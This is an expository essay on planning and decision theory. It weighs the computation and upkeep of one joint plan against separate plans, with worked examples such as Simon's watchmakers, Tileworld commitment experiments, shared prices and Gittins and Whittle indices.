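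In the earlier table of gains, seven of the ten pairs are linked. If there are no other links, *ω* is 2 and the ceiling is about 490 billion steps. If the biologist ignores the four weakest links, which account for 27 of the estimated 120 hours gained, the remaining links form no loop. Then *ω* is 1 and the ceiling falls to about 106 million steps, a reduction by a factor of 4,600. The biologist would still have to check by hand that the bathroom is finished before the parent comes to stay, because that is one of the ignored links.

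The bound doesn't help when one activity is nearly as large as all the activities combined. Planning that activity alone is then about as hard as planning everything, and Brafman and Domshlak suggest treating the whole as one problem. *Factored Planning* describes a method with a similar limit, because the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the largest part. If the laboratory involves nearly all of the biologist's decisions, adding the other activities to the laboratory plan may take little extra search.

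### How many facts a planner has to track

We can also measure a problem's difficulty by how many facts the planner has to consider together. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner call this number the problem's width, *w*. Their search keeps a new state only if it contains some combination of at most *w* facts that no earlier state contained. With *n* facts, it keeps at most about *n*ʷ states. For 100 yes-or-no facts and a width of 2, that is about 10,000 states out of a possible 10³⁰. The program doesn't need to know the width in advance, because it can try 1, then 2, and so on.

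Lipovetzky and Geffner took standard planning problems with several goals and split them into 37,921 problems with one goal each. Averaged across problem types, a width of 1 was enough for 37% of these and a width of 2 for another 51%. Their program solved 34,627 of the single-goal problems, while an ordinary breadth-first search with the same time and memory solved 8,762. They conclude that the single goals are mostly easy and that combining them makes the standard problems hard.

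They then had the program reach the goals of each original problem one after another, without undoing those it had already reached. This often worked well. On the Depots problems, it solved 21 of 22, while a planner that estimated the distance to all the goals at once solved 11. But in NoMystery, where trucks make deliveries on limited fuel, it solved none of the 20 problems and the other planner solved six, although each goal on its own had a width of 2.

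NoMystery is difficult for a serial planner because fuel used on an early delivery is no longer available for later ones. The planner is sure to find a plan only where it can always recover from an earlier choice. An agent should therefore be most willing to spend computation on joint search where its activities use up something it cannot replace, like the biologist's only sabbatical.

### When dividing the problem makes it harder

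An agent can also divide a problem by level of detail, making a rough plan first and then filling it in. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that this can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, under assumptions that are difficult to guarantee. But a badly chosen hierarchy can turn a linear search into an exponential one. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 1995) gives a problem where two hierarchies differ only in which fact of each pair comes first, yet one leads to an exponentially longer plan than the other.

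Their problem works like a stack of paired switches, all off at the start. In each pair, the agent can flip one switch only while both switches in the pair below are off, and the other only while both are on. The goal is to turn on the top pair. In the good order, the agent flips the switch that needs the lower pair off, turns the lower pair on, and then flips the other switch. In the bad order, it turns the lower pair on first, flips the switch that needs it on, and then has to turn the lower pair off to flip the other. The lower pair changes twice instead of once, which doubles the work at every level.

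For *n* switches, the good hierarchy produces a plan of *n* steps and the bad one produces a plan of 2^(*n*/2 + 1) − 2 steps. The bad hierarchy's plan has 2,046 steps with 20 switches and more than two million with 40. A planner that has no hierarchy but follows a simple rule of reusing actions already in the plan where possible solves the same problem in polynomial time.

The agent could not easily have computed the right hierarchy first. Alpine, a program that builds hierarchies automatically, chooses arbitrarily between the good one and the bad one. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that always making the choice that allows the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Grouping activities raises the same difficulty, since there are 52 ways to divide five activities into groups and 115,975 ways to divide ten. An agent that planned for every grouping to compare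 them would lose the time that grouping was supposed to save.

A test that needs less computation is to make a few rough plans and count how many still work when the agent adds the details. Bacchus and Yang, whose analysis Bäckström and Jonsson summarise, found that search is fast when nearly all rough plans work and also when nearly none do, because the planner quickly discovers that they fail. Search is much slower in between. If about half of the biologist's rough yearly plans fail when broken down into weeks, planning from the top down may take more computation than it saves.

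### Estimating the cost without running the search

A program that cannot finish a search can still run the beginning of it and estimate *b* by dividing the number of states at one depth by the number at the depth before. Suppose a planner finds 9,000 states at depth four and 72,000 at depth five, a ratio of 8. If the plan has twelve steps, the search will reach 72,000 × 8⁷, or about 150 billion states, at depth twelve, which takes 42 hours at a million states a second.

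Small errors in these inputs can greatly change the estimated search time. If the ratio is really 9, the search takes 96 hours, and if the plan has fourteen steps instead of twelve, it takes about 112 days. Depth is usually harder to guess than the branching factor. The total length of the separate plans is a reasonable first estimate of depth, which can be lowered if the plans share actions and raised if they interfere with each other.

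Since people cannot count states, they can estimate the planning time by timing themselves on part of the problem. For example, the biologist might need two hours to draw up a joint timetable for the laboratory and the parent's care, and five hours once teaching is included. If each further activity also multiplies the time by 2.5, a joint plan for all five would take about 31 hours. Five separate plans at 15 minutes each would take 1.25 hours, so the joint plan would take about 30 hours more, as the earlier calculation assumed.

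Two timings are weak evidence for a trend. If the factor were 3, finding the joint plan would take about 44 extra hours, and the first year's net saving would fall from 38 hours to 24. The factor could also drop, since saving and repairs have few strong links to the first three activities. Timing a third step would be worthwhile before relying on the trend.

*b*ᵈ is closer to an upper limit on the amount of search than to a forecast of it. Korf estimated that a blind search at a million moves a second would take 700,000 years on average to solve a full-sized Rubik's Cube, but people solve it with sequences they have learned. An agent that knows its activities well will also skip most of the combinations.

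The opposite mistake is to use Korf's formula for separate plans, which gives 108 sequences in the first example, when the activities interact. Pursuing them separately then also requires computation to find and repair clashes. In Ephrati and Rosenschein's method, agents plan their subgoals separately and then combine the results, which takes longer the more the plans overlap. If the biologist leaves this work out, a joint plan will seem to need more computation, relative to separate plans, than it does.

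An agent can also set the search time in advance and take the best plan it has found by then. If the biologist allows ten hours for planning, the calculation should use the gain from the best plan found in that time, not the 120-hour gain that a full search might find.

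## Estimate the cost of keeping a joint plan up to date

An agent does the search once, but it has to keep the plan current for as long as it uses the plan. In a joint plan, a change in one activity can force revisions in others, which may force further revisions.

### How one change spreads

Suppose a technician resigns and the biologist moves the laboratory's busy month from March to May. The sibling's stay now falls in the wrong month, so the plan for the parent's care has to change. The students sit their practical exam in May, so the course has to change too. With separate plans, the biologist would have revised the laboratory timetable and left the other plans alone until one conflicted with it.

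Let *λ* be the number of outside changes a year, and *R* the average number of further revisions that each revision forces. One change then leads to 1 + *R* + *R*² + … revisions, which add up to 1/(1 − *R*) if *R* is below 1. A separate planner makes the first of these revisions too, so a joint plan adds

*λR*/(1 − *R*)

revisions a year.

The earlier figure of an extra hour a week fits one outside change a week, an hour per revision and an *R* of 0.5. Upkeep would double from 52 hours a year to 104 if outside changes came twice as often, or if *R* rose to 2/3. If *R* rose to 0.8, upkeep would take 208 hours. If *R* reaches 1, the revisions never die out on average, and the agent does better to redo the whole plan.

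*R* grows with coupling because it is roughly the number of links per activity times the chance that a revision to one activity upsets a linked one. Seven of the biologist's ten pairs of activities are linked, an average of 2.8 links per activity, so *R* is 0.5 if a revision upsets each linked activity about 18% of the time. If the biologist left the four weakest links out of the plan, the average would drop to 1.2 links, *R* to about 0.21 and upkeep to about 14 hours a year. The biologist would save 38 hours of upkeep a year but lose 27 hours of gain.

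An agent can estimate *R* by logging outside changes and the revisions they lead to. If four outside changes in a month lead to eight revisions in all, each change leads to two on average, and *R* is 0.5. A month is a short sample, though, and with twelve revisions instead of eight, the estimate would be 2/3.

Two activities can be strongly linked without often forcing changes to each other's plans. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) describes a model by the economist Jacques Crémer in which a firm groups its units into divisions. The firm can adjust transfers within a division in response to surprises, but it has to fix transfers between divisions in advance. The best grouping makes the transfers between divisions as predictable as possible. By this reasoning, the biologist could leave a large but regular pension payment out of the joint plan and include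 a smaller expense that changes every month.

Data from real firms suggest that running costs can be as large as the gains from integration. *Diversification, Coordination Costs and Organizational Rigidity* uses census data on taxi and limousine companies. In established companies that diversified, organisational rigidity alone reduced paid miles per taxi by 16%, after controlling for the other costs and benefits of diversifying. In the supply-chain studies, joint planning saved an average of 11.1%. The two figures come from different industries, so one cannot be subtracted from the other.

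### Two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for building things in separate parts is a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity*. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Hora has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies, but a call destroys only the one he is working on.

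Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call while a watchmaker adds any one part, so the chance of adding it undisturbed is *p* = 0.99. Let *S*ₙ be the average number of steps needed to put *n* parts together. Adding the last part takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and before each attempt the watchmaker has to assemble the other *n* − 1 parts. So *S*ₙ = (*S*ₙ₋₁ + 1)/*p*, and since no parts take no steps,

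*S*ₙ = (*p*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *p*).

This gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus's 1,000 parts. An assembly of ten parts takes 10.57 steps, so Hora's 111 assemblies take 1,174. Tempus needs nearly 2,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

Simon's paper says about 4,000 times. Simon reached that figure by combining three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies.
- Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption, 100 parts against 5.
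- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts to complete an assembly.

In *Suggestions for classroom discussion of "The Architecture of Complexity"*, written for an MIT course, Saltzer (1996) traces the error to the second ratio. Simon should have compared the work lost per completed assembly instead of per interruption. Hora finishes nine attempts out of ten without an interruption. An average attempt takes Hora about 9.6 steps and Tempus about 100, so the factor should be about 10 instead of 20.

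The result depends far more on how often the telephone rings than on this correction.

| Chance of a call per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus's time relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,974 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

Without interruptions, Tempus is faster, because joining the subassemblies takes Hora 110 extra steps. Similarly, an agent whose circumstances rarely change has little reason to split its plan just to protect it from interruptions.

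### Why a plan is easier to save than a watch

Most plans remain partly usable after an interruption. If the builders cancel, the biologist's pension payments and laboratory timetable can stay the same. Hora's enormous advantage over Tempus comes from the assumption that an interruption destroys all the unfinished work. If a call cost Tempus only the last ten parts instead of the whole watch, each step would add 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 parts on average, and Tempus would finish in about 1,120 steps, slightly ahead of Hora. If a call cost 50 parts, the watch would take about 2,040 steps.

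*Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012) tests how much of a plan an agent can keep when the world changes while it is still planning. Its algorithm checks whether each unexpected change matters to the plan and repairs the affected parts, which was more efficient than planning again from scratch. Repairing the plan as changes arrived also worked better than finishing it first and repairing it once at the end. The experiments changed the state of the world but not the goals.

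To repair only part of a plan, an agent has to know which decisions depend on the fact that changed. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) describes agents that track everything in their surroundings that a subtask's reasoning relies on. These agents did better than agents that tracked less in a fast-changing simulation, but the paper notes that they may reconsider too readily in settings where little changes.

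Other people may also have made plans that depend on the agent's. For this reason, *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) treats replanning as a different problem from planning. A new plan has to suit the changed situation, but the agent also has commitments from the old plan, and breaking one carries a penalty. If the sibling has already booked leave for March, moving the laboratory's busy month disrupts the sibling's plans as well as taking an hour to redo the timetable.

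### Partial plans and filters

An agent can avoid some revisions by deciding less in advance. Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), argue that a bounded agent's plans should be partial. A plan can leave some periods of time open, or settle on an end and leave the means for later. In their example, someone plans to buy a book and then spends all their cash at lunch. A plan to pay in cash would have to change, but one that left the method of payment open still works because the person can use a credit card.

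Bratman and colleagues also designed their agent so that its plans would reduce how much it has to think. An agent that has decided to attend a one o'clock meeting can stop considering options that would make it miss the meeting.

1. One component proposes ways to fill in the plans the agent already has. Another proposes new options when something in the environment changes.
2. A compatibility filter compares each option with the agent's existing plans. Options that fit go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against each other.
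3. An override looks for problems and opportunities that meet conditions set in advance. If an incompatible option meets one, the agent weighs it against the plan it conflicts with.
4. The agent ignores any other incompatible option.

The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. For instance, it could check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. Such a filter will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with the plan, or block a compatible one.

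Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious if it reconsiders its plan when an incompatible option comes up, and bold if it keeps to the plan. Their example is a repair robot that plans to fix a computer display by replacing the picture tube and brings a new tube.

| What the robot finds | What it does | Whether this pays |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
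| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the small benefit is not worth the deliberation |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the deliberation changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be quick | Carries on | No |
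| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes |

No override can get all six cases right, because the robot would have to deliberate to find out whether deliberation was worthwhile. If a designer makes the override less sensitive to avoid wasted deliberation, the robot will miss more good opportunities. The best setting depends on what is at stake. The robot should usually reconsider when it finds an alternative to replacing an expensive tube, and usually ignore the difference between two kinds of tube that are almost equally good.

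### How often to reconsider

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced the Tileworld, a simulation for testing such settings. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by bringing tiles to holes, while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear. The experimenter controls how fast the grid changes and how readily the agent reconsiders its plans.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which never reconsidered, with cautious agents, which reconsidered before every step. According to *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

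Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where the agent had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for tiles that matched the hole's shape. It compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one square.

Agents that were more committed to their plans tended to score higher. As the world changed faster, the gap between the most and least committed agents widened and then narrowed, but the least committed agent never scored higher than the most committed one. The difference was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest.

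Pollack explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent has time to think about everything, so ignoring options helps little. As the world speeds up, more options arrive and the agent has less time for each, so ignoring them helps more. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a few of its tasks, so missing a good opportunity does more harm.

The two experiments gave conflicting results for fast-changing worlds. One possible reason is that Pollack's filter had an override for important options, while Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents never reconsidered. Pollack also notes that Kinny and Georgeff used a somewhat different notion of filtering. Neither experiment varied how strongly the agent's goals affected one another. When goals affect one another strongly, reconsidering the plan takes longer, which should make commitment more valuable, but an outdated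 plan may also do more harm.

A simple model shows how an agent might set its own schedule. Suppose a review takes *r* hours, *λ* changes happen each week, and each change costs *c* hours a week until the agent deals with it. If the agent reviews its plan every *T* weeks, a change waits *T*/2 weeks on average, and the total weekly cost is

*r*/*T* + *λcT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*r*/(*λc*)).

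If there is one change a week, a review takes an hour, and each neglected change wastes half an hour a week, the biologist should review the plan every two weeks. Reviews and neglected changes would then take up an average of one hour a week in total. If changes came twice as often, the best interval would be about ten days and the total time would rise by only 41%, because each review would deal with several changes at once. These figures are based on the assumption that a neglected change does steady, modest harm. A new grant deadline could do much more harm if it were neglected for two weeks, so it should trigger a review at once, as an override would.

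### Delay in a central plan

A planner that covers many activities has to collect information from all of them, and the information gets older in the meantime. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) models a firm's managers as processors of limited capacity. In this model, a network of managers is efficient if no other network could reach a decision sooner with the same number of managers, or as soon with fewer.

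Suppose the managers must combine *n* reports, for example by adding up sales figures or picking the best project. If they can combine all pairs at the same time, *n* reports become *n*/2 after one round, *n*/4 after two, and a single result after about log₂ *n* rounds. Combining 1,024 reports takes ten rounds, and combining twice as many takes one more. Extra managers cannot reduce the number of rounds, since each round can at best halve the number of reports.

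With only *P* managers, Radner's fastest arrangement needs

*n*/*P* + log₂ *P*

units of time, as Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, explain. Each manager first works through an equal share of the reports, and then pairs of managers merge their results until one result remains. If everyone reports directly to a single boss, the time is *n*/(*P* − 1) + *P* − 1, because the boss has to read the summaries one after another. For 56 reports and eight managers, the fastest arrangement takes 10 units and the single boss takes 15. Schulte and Grüner also consider managers who sometimes misjudge which of two options is better. The fastest arrangement still chooses the best option more often than the single boss does.

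Splitting up decisions lets an organisation use fresher information. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) compares two ways of dividing a resource among shops. A central office that deals with all *n* shops directly takes 4 + log₂ *n* periods to decide, so with 64 shops its data are ten periods old. If it instead allocates the resource to eight divisions, and each division then allocates its share among eight shops, the divisions use data that are seven periods old. However, this takes 225 operations instead of 193, and the central office's own data are 14 periods old.

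The value of fresher data depends on how fast conditions change. In Van Zandt's model, each shop's situation is *β* times its situation in the previous period, plus a random shock, so after *d* periods *βᵈ* of an old report still applies. If *β* is 0.9, that is 48% after seven periods, 35% after ten and 23% after 14. If *β* is 0.99, it is 93%, 90% and 87%, and the delay hardly matters. Van Zandt finds that when managers' time costs money, the best size for a firm falls as conditions change faster.

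*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) shows that when information takes time to process, larger firms can have lower or higher average costs, depending on the statistical assumptions. The firms it studies have to forecast the total of many changing quantities, such as demand at different sales offices. Time spent processing fresh information about one office can't be spent on another, which puts large firms at a disadvantage. But in a large firm, independent, unexpected changes in demand partly cancel out, and information about one office may help to predict demand at others. A firm can also combine recent figures from some offices with older figures from the rest.

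One person has to read reports one at a time, so the time needed grows in proportion to the number of activities rather than to its logarithm. With five activities, reading causes little delay, but waiting for the next review may cause a long one. If the biologist revises the joint plan only on Sundays, a culture that fails on Monday could disrupt the laboratory for six days. With a separate laboratory plan, the biologist could revise it the same day.

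### What separate pursuit costs to run

Separate activities that affect each other also take ongoing time and computation, because they have to exchange messages, wait for one another and resolve conflicts. If the biologist reviews the care plan once a week and the laboratory plan whenever something changes, a change in the laboratory takes half a week on average to reach the care plan. Messages can also leave out something important, as happens in handoffs between language-model agents.

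Economists have studied this cost in the division of labour. Workers usually become more productive when they specialise in fewer tasks, but someone then has to coordinate them. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published 1992) argues that coordination costs and the amount of general knowledge available limit specialisation more often than the size of the market, the traditional explanation, does.

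Suppose that each member of a team of *n* specialists produces 10√*n* units and loses *n* units to coordination. Net output per person, 10√*n* − *n*, is highest with 25 specialists, or with about six if the coordination loss doubles. An agent that splits its work among many narrow plans faces the same limit, and it may do better with a few broader plans when messages and clashes take up a lot of its time.

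The agent should therefore subtract the upkeep of separate plans from that of the joint plan. The biologist's 52 hours counted only the revisions that a joint plan adds. Suppose the separate plans would clash 13 times a year, each clash would take two hours of messages and rearranging, and the joint plan would prevent them all. The joint plan would then add 26 hours of upkeep instead of 52, and its net saving in the first year would rise from 38 hours to 64. Any other loss from a clash, such as a spoiled batch of cells, already counts towards the integration gain and should not be counted again here.

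Repairs also affect whether the biologist should leave the four weakest links out of the joint plan. Leaving them out saved 38 hours of upkeep but gave up 27 hours of gain, so it is worthwhile only if the resulting clashes take less than 11 hours a year to sort out.

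## Choose an arrangement between one plan and separate goals

An agent can also choose something between a single plan for all its activities and separate plans that ignore each other. It can link the activities through a budget, a price or a rule, or compare their finished plans. Passing more information between activities lets the agent handle more kinds of interaction, but usually takes more computation.

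### Fixed budgets

The simplest arrangement gives each activity a fixed share of the agent's time or money, as people do when they set aside separate sums for rent and holidays. The agent then plans each activity within its share, without considering the others, until it sets new shares.

Suppose three activities are worth 3, 4 and 5 times the square root of the hours they get, and the agent has 50 hours. If each gets a third of the hours, the total value is 12 × √16.67, or about 49. The best division has a total value of 50, so an equal split loses only 2%.

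Equal budgets lose much more when the activities differ more. With multipliers of 1, 1 and 10, equal budgets would still yield about 49, because the multipliers still add up to 12. The best division would yield about 71. Fixed budgets also work badly when needs change, because one activity may have hours to spare while another runs out.

### Shared prices

A shared price is a charge per unit of a common resource. Each activity's planner requests the amount that gives the greatest value after paying the charge. If the price is *p* per hour and the activity's multiplier is *w*, the planner chooses the hours *h* that maximise

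*w*√*h* − *ph*.

One more hour adds about *w*/(2√*h*), so the planner stops when this equals *p*, which gives *h* = (*w*/(2*p*))². At a price of 0.5, the three planners request 9, 16 and 25 hours. The requests add up to 50 hours, and the total value is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 + 5 × 5 = 50.

The mathematics behind this is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which replaces a limit on a resource with a charge for using it. The agent maximises

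*L* = 3√*h*₁ + 4√*h*₂ + 5√*h*₃ − *p*(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ − 50).

For a given price, *L* is the constant 50*p* plus one term for each activity, so each planner can maximise its own term without information about the others.

No other division of the 50 hours can do better. The planners have already maximised value after charges, which totals 50 − 25 = 25, so another division would yield at most 25 after charges. Its charges would also total at most 25, so its value before charges is at most 50. The argument works for any activities linked only by a shared budget, with or without the square roots, as long as some price makes the requests add up exactly to that budget.

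The price is also roughly what an extra hour would be worth. With 51 hours, the best division would yield about 50.5, so the agent should buy an extra hour if it costs less than about 0.5.

A coordinator, which could be a short routine inside the agent, has to find the price. It can try a price, add up the requests, and raise the price if they exceed 50 hours or lower it if they fall short. If it starts with a range from 0.25 to 1 and always tries the midpoint of the remaining range, the fifth trial is at about 0.508, where the requests total 48.5 hours. In each trial, the coordinator sends each planner only one number and gets one back, but the planners have to solve their problems again. At 15 minutes per problem, five trials with three planners take 3¾ hours.

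A coordinator that knows how requests respond to the price can save most of that time. In this example, requests are inversely proportional to the square of the price. At a price of 1 they total 12.5 hours, a quarter of the budget, so the coordinator can reach the right price in one step by halving it. It has to adjust the price again when circumstances change. For example, if the largest multiplier rises from 5 to 6, requests at a price of 0.5 total 61 hours, and the right price becomes about 0.55.

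Prices work badly for projects that are worthless without a large amount of time. Suppose an agent has 50 hours and two projects, each worth 10 with 30 hours and nothing with less. Below a price of ⅓ per hour, both planners request 30 hours, or 60 in total, and above it neither requests any. At exactly ⅓, each planner is indifferent between requesting 30 hours and requesting none, so the coordinator has to choose one project itself.

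A single value for every hour also doesn't account for timing. The biologist could assign a higher value to hours in busy weeks, but would then have up to 52 values to find. Even with weekly values, John, who makes separate trips for bread and milk, would not learn that he could drive straight from one shop to the other.

### Scores for one activity at a time

Some agents can work on only one activity at a time and have to decide which comes next. With an index rule, the agent gives each activity a score based on that activity alone, then compares only the scores and works on the activity with the highest one.

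The best-known score is the Gittins index. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it using an agent that can either continue an activity or stop and take a guaranteed fixed payment. The index is the smallest payment at which stopping immediately is as good as continuing.

In their example, an agent has opened a box containing a prize of 10. It can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each, but can keep only one prize. One of these boxes has an equal chance of containing 14 or nothing. The other has a one in five chance of containing 18, and otherwise contains nothing.

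If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the first, which would leave it with 11 on average, compared with 10.6 for the second. But the first box has an index of 12, because an agent already holding 12 would gain ½ × (14 − 12) = 1 by opening it, which equals the cost. The second has an index of 13. Under the index rule, the agent therefore opens the second box first, and opens the other only if the second is empty. This order yields 11.4 on average, while the reverse yields 11.3.

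A theorem that Gittins and Jones published in 1974 shows that always working on the activity with the highest index is optimal under four conditions:

- The agent works on one activity at a time.
- The other activities stay frozen until the agent returns to them.
- The activities develop independently of one another.
- The agent plans over an infinite horizon, and each period of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion.

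*A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) notes that the theorem fails without its conditions on the horizon, discounting and working on one activity at a time. Scully and Terenin's version also covers some undiscounted problems that are certain to end, such as the one with the boxes.

Where the theorem applies, the agent loses nothing by evaluating its activities separately, and it saves much computation. Ten activities with ten states each have ten billion joint states, but the agent needs only 100 scores. The calculation also stays manageable over long periods. For 750 periods, it takes about 280,000 individual calculations, according to a formula in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015).

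An index is closely related to a shared price. *bandit theory part i* (2016), a blog post, presents a proof by Richard Weber that treats the index as the highest charge worth paying to work on an activity. The agent in effect gives its next hour to the activity with the highest such charge.

### Why switching costs break the theorem

Agents often lose time when they change activities. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that no index is optimal in all problems where switching carries a penalty, even if the penalty is the same for every switch. This holds even when the index can give an activity one score while the agent is working on it and another while the activity is idle.

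In their counterexample, every switch subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward, and each period of delay halves a reward's value. An activity with a success chance of *x* gives a reward of *x* in its first period. It then gives 1 in every later period if it succeeds, or nothing if it fails. The agent is working on activity A, which has a success chance of 3/17, and could switch to activity B, which has a success chance of 27/50.

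The agent's best plan is to stay with A for one period and switch to B if A fails, which is worth about 0.592. Switching to B immediately is worth 0.580. The agent must score A at 0.300 and B at 0.302 to choose correctly between either one and an activity that pays a sure amount. But an agent that followed these scores would switch to B immediately, because B's is higher.

B's score is too high here because it includes the value of going back if B fails. Going back to an activity that yields a certain 0.302 each period would be worth 0.604 in total, which is more than the switching cost of 0.5, but going back to A would be worth only 0.353. The right score for B therefore depends on which activity the agent is leaving, so it cannot be calculated from B alone.

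A one-time cost of starting an activity does not cause this problem, as the boxes show. For repeated costs, *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* computes one index for continuing an activity and another for switching to it, which together partly describe the best policy. For one class of activities, *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) gives a similar rule that guarantees at least half the best possible reward. If the biologist needs an hour to resume a grant application after each interruption, planning whole days for the application may be simpler than comparing scores every hour.

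### Activities that change while unattended

The Gittins theorem also requires neglected activities to stay as they are, but cell cultures die and a parent's health can decline while the biologist is busy elsewhere. In the late 1980s, Peter Whittle proposed an index for activities that change while neglected, which are called restless bandits. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) explains the method for an agent that can attend to *M* of its *N* activities in each period.

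1. Replace the limit with a looser one, so that the agent attends to *M* activities on average instead of exactly *M* every time.
2. Pay the agent an amount *λ* for each activity it leaves alone. This is a Lagrange multiplier, like the price of an hour, and it splits the problem into one problem per activity.
3. Find the value of *λ* at which attending to an activity and leaving it alone are equally good. That value is the activity's index in its current state.
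4. Attend to the *M* activities with the highest indices.

Suppose the biologist has one free evening a week for either the laboratory's accounts or the garden. The accounts cost nothing in a week when the biologist deals with them, £5 in the next week, £10 in the week after, and so on. The garden costs £1, £2 and so on in the same way. If an activity's weekly cost rises by *w*, and the biologist last attended to it *n* weeks ago, its index is

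*wn*(*n* + 1)/2.

The accounts have an index of 5 after one week. The garden's index is 1 after one week, 3 after two and 6 after three, so the biologist gardens every third week and does the accounts in the other two. This costs an average of £2.67 a week. Gardening every second week would cost £3 and every fourth week £2.75, so the index rule gives the best schedule here.

The rule doesn't always work this well. Some activities have no Whittle index, because raising the payment for leaving them alone can lead the agent to attend to them in a state where it previously would not. Even when every activity has an index, the rule is generally not optimal. Its results approach the best possible as *N* and *M* grow in proportion. However, this holds only under a stability condition that is usually hard to check, and it guarantees nothing for an agent with five activities.

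Events that affect all activities at once can cause further trouble. Niño-Mora describes a study by Brown and Zhang in which changing outside conditions affect the activities' rewards and the amount of the shared resource. Even with very many activities, a method based on Lagrangian prices did not approach the best result, while a method that adapted to the outside conditions did.

Finding the exact optimum is much harder than computing indices. In *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) contrast ordinary bandits, which have a simple solution, with the control of a network of queues, which provably takes exponential time in the worst case. The journal version, *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, shows that the restless bandit problem is complete for polynomial space. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with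 a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient method for any of them. According to Niño-Mora, the problem remains this hard even when every activity changes in a fully predictable way.

In practice, agents therefore use approximations. *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (2026) describes Whittle's index as a heuristic that scales to large problems and often has a computable limit on the loss from using it. An agent can also use model predictive control, which means planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) applies this method to activities that differ from one another.

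### Rules agreed in advance

Prices and scores help an agent divide a resource, but separate plans can also clash over the order of actions. *Coordination for Agents with Freedom of Choice* (Pijper, 2010) distinguishes coordination before, during and after planning. Coordinating beforehand, called coordination by design, means restricting the plans so that any combination of them will work. For example, a team of football-playing robots can decide before a match which robot will take the corner kicks.

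Suppose the laboratory has to grow cultures before the biologist can hold a practical class, and the biologist has to recruit student assistants from the course before running a large experiment. The research plan puts the experiment before the cultures, and the teaching plan puts the class before recruitment. Each plan is reasonable alone, but together they form a loop in which the experiment must follow recruitment, recruitment must follow the class, the class must follow the cultures, and the cultures must follow the experiment.

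The laboratory can prevent this by always growing the cultures before it starts the experiment. With this rule, the biologist can plan the course in either order without looking at the research plan. The rule is the only information the activities share, and the biologist can reuse it every year.

Good rules can be hard to find. Pijper shows that checking whether all independently made plans will fit together is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Finding a small enough set of rules to guarantee that the plans fit together is even harder. *Plan coordination mechanisms and the price of autonomy* presents an algorithm that finds workable rules, but not always the fewest. The algorithm performs very badly on some kinds of problem and almost perfectly on another.

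Rules also exclude some workable plans, possibly including the best one. The price of autonomy measures the loss by dividing the cost of the independently made plans by the cost of the best joint plan. John drives 4 miles if he buys bread and milk on separate trips and 3.5 if he combines them, so the price of autonomy is about 1.14. His separate trips need no rules because they never clash, so even perfect rules would not have saved him the half mile.

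### Merging finished plans

The agent can find such savings by planning each activity separately and then comparing the finished plans. Yang and colleagues start with one plan per goal and combine the plans as follows.

1. Put the actions from all the plans into one network, keeping the order within each plan.
2. Add the interactions between plans, such as actions that must happen in a certain order or at the same time.
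3. Check the network for loops. If there is one, these plans cannot be combined.
4. Merge actions wherever one can do the work of several at a lower cost.

The first three steps take on the order of *n*³ time for *n* actions, so they take up to eight times as long when the number of actions doubles. Finding the optimal way to merge the actions is NP-hard.

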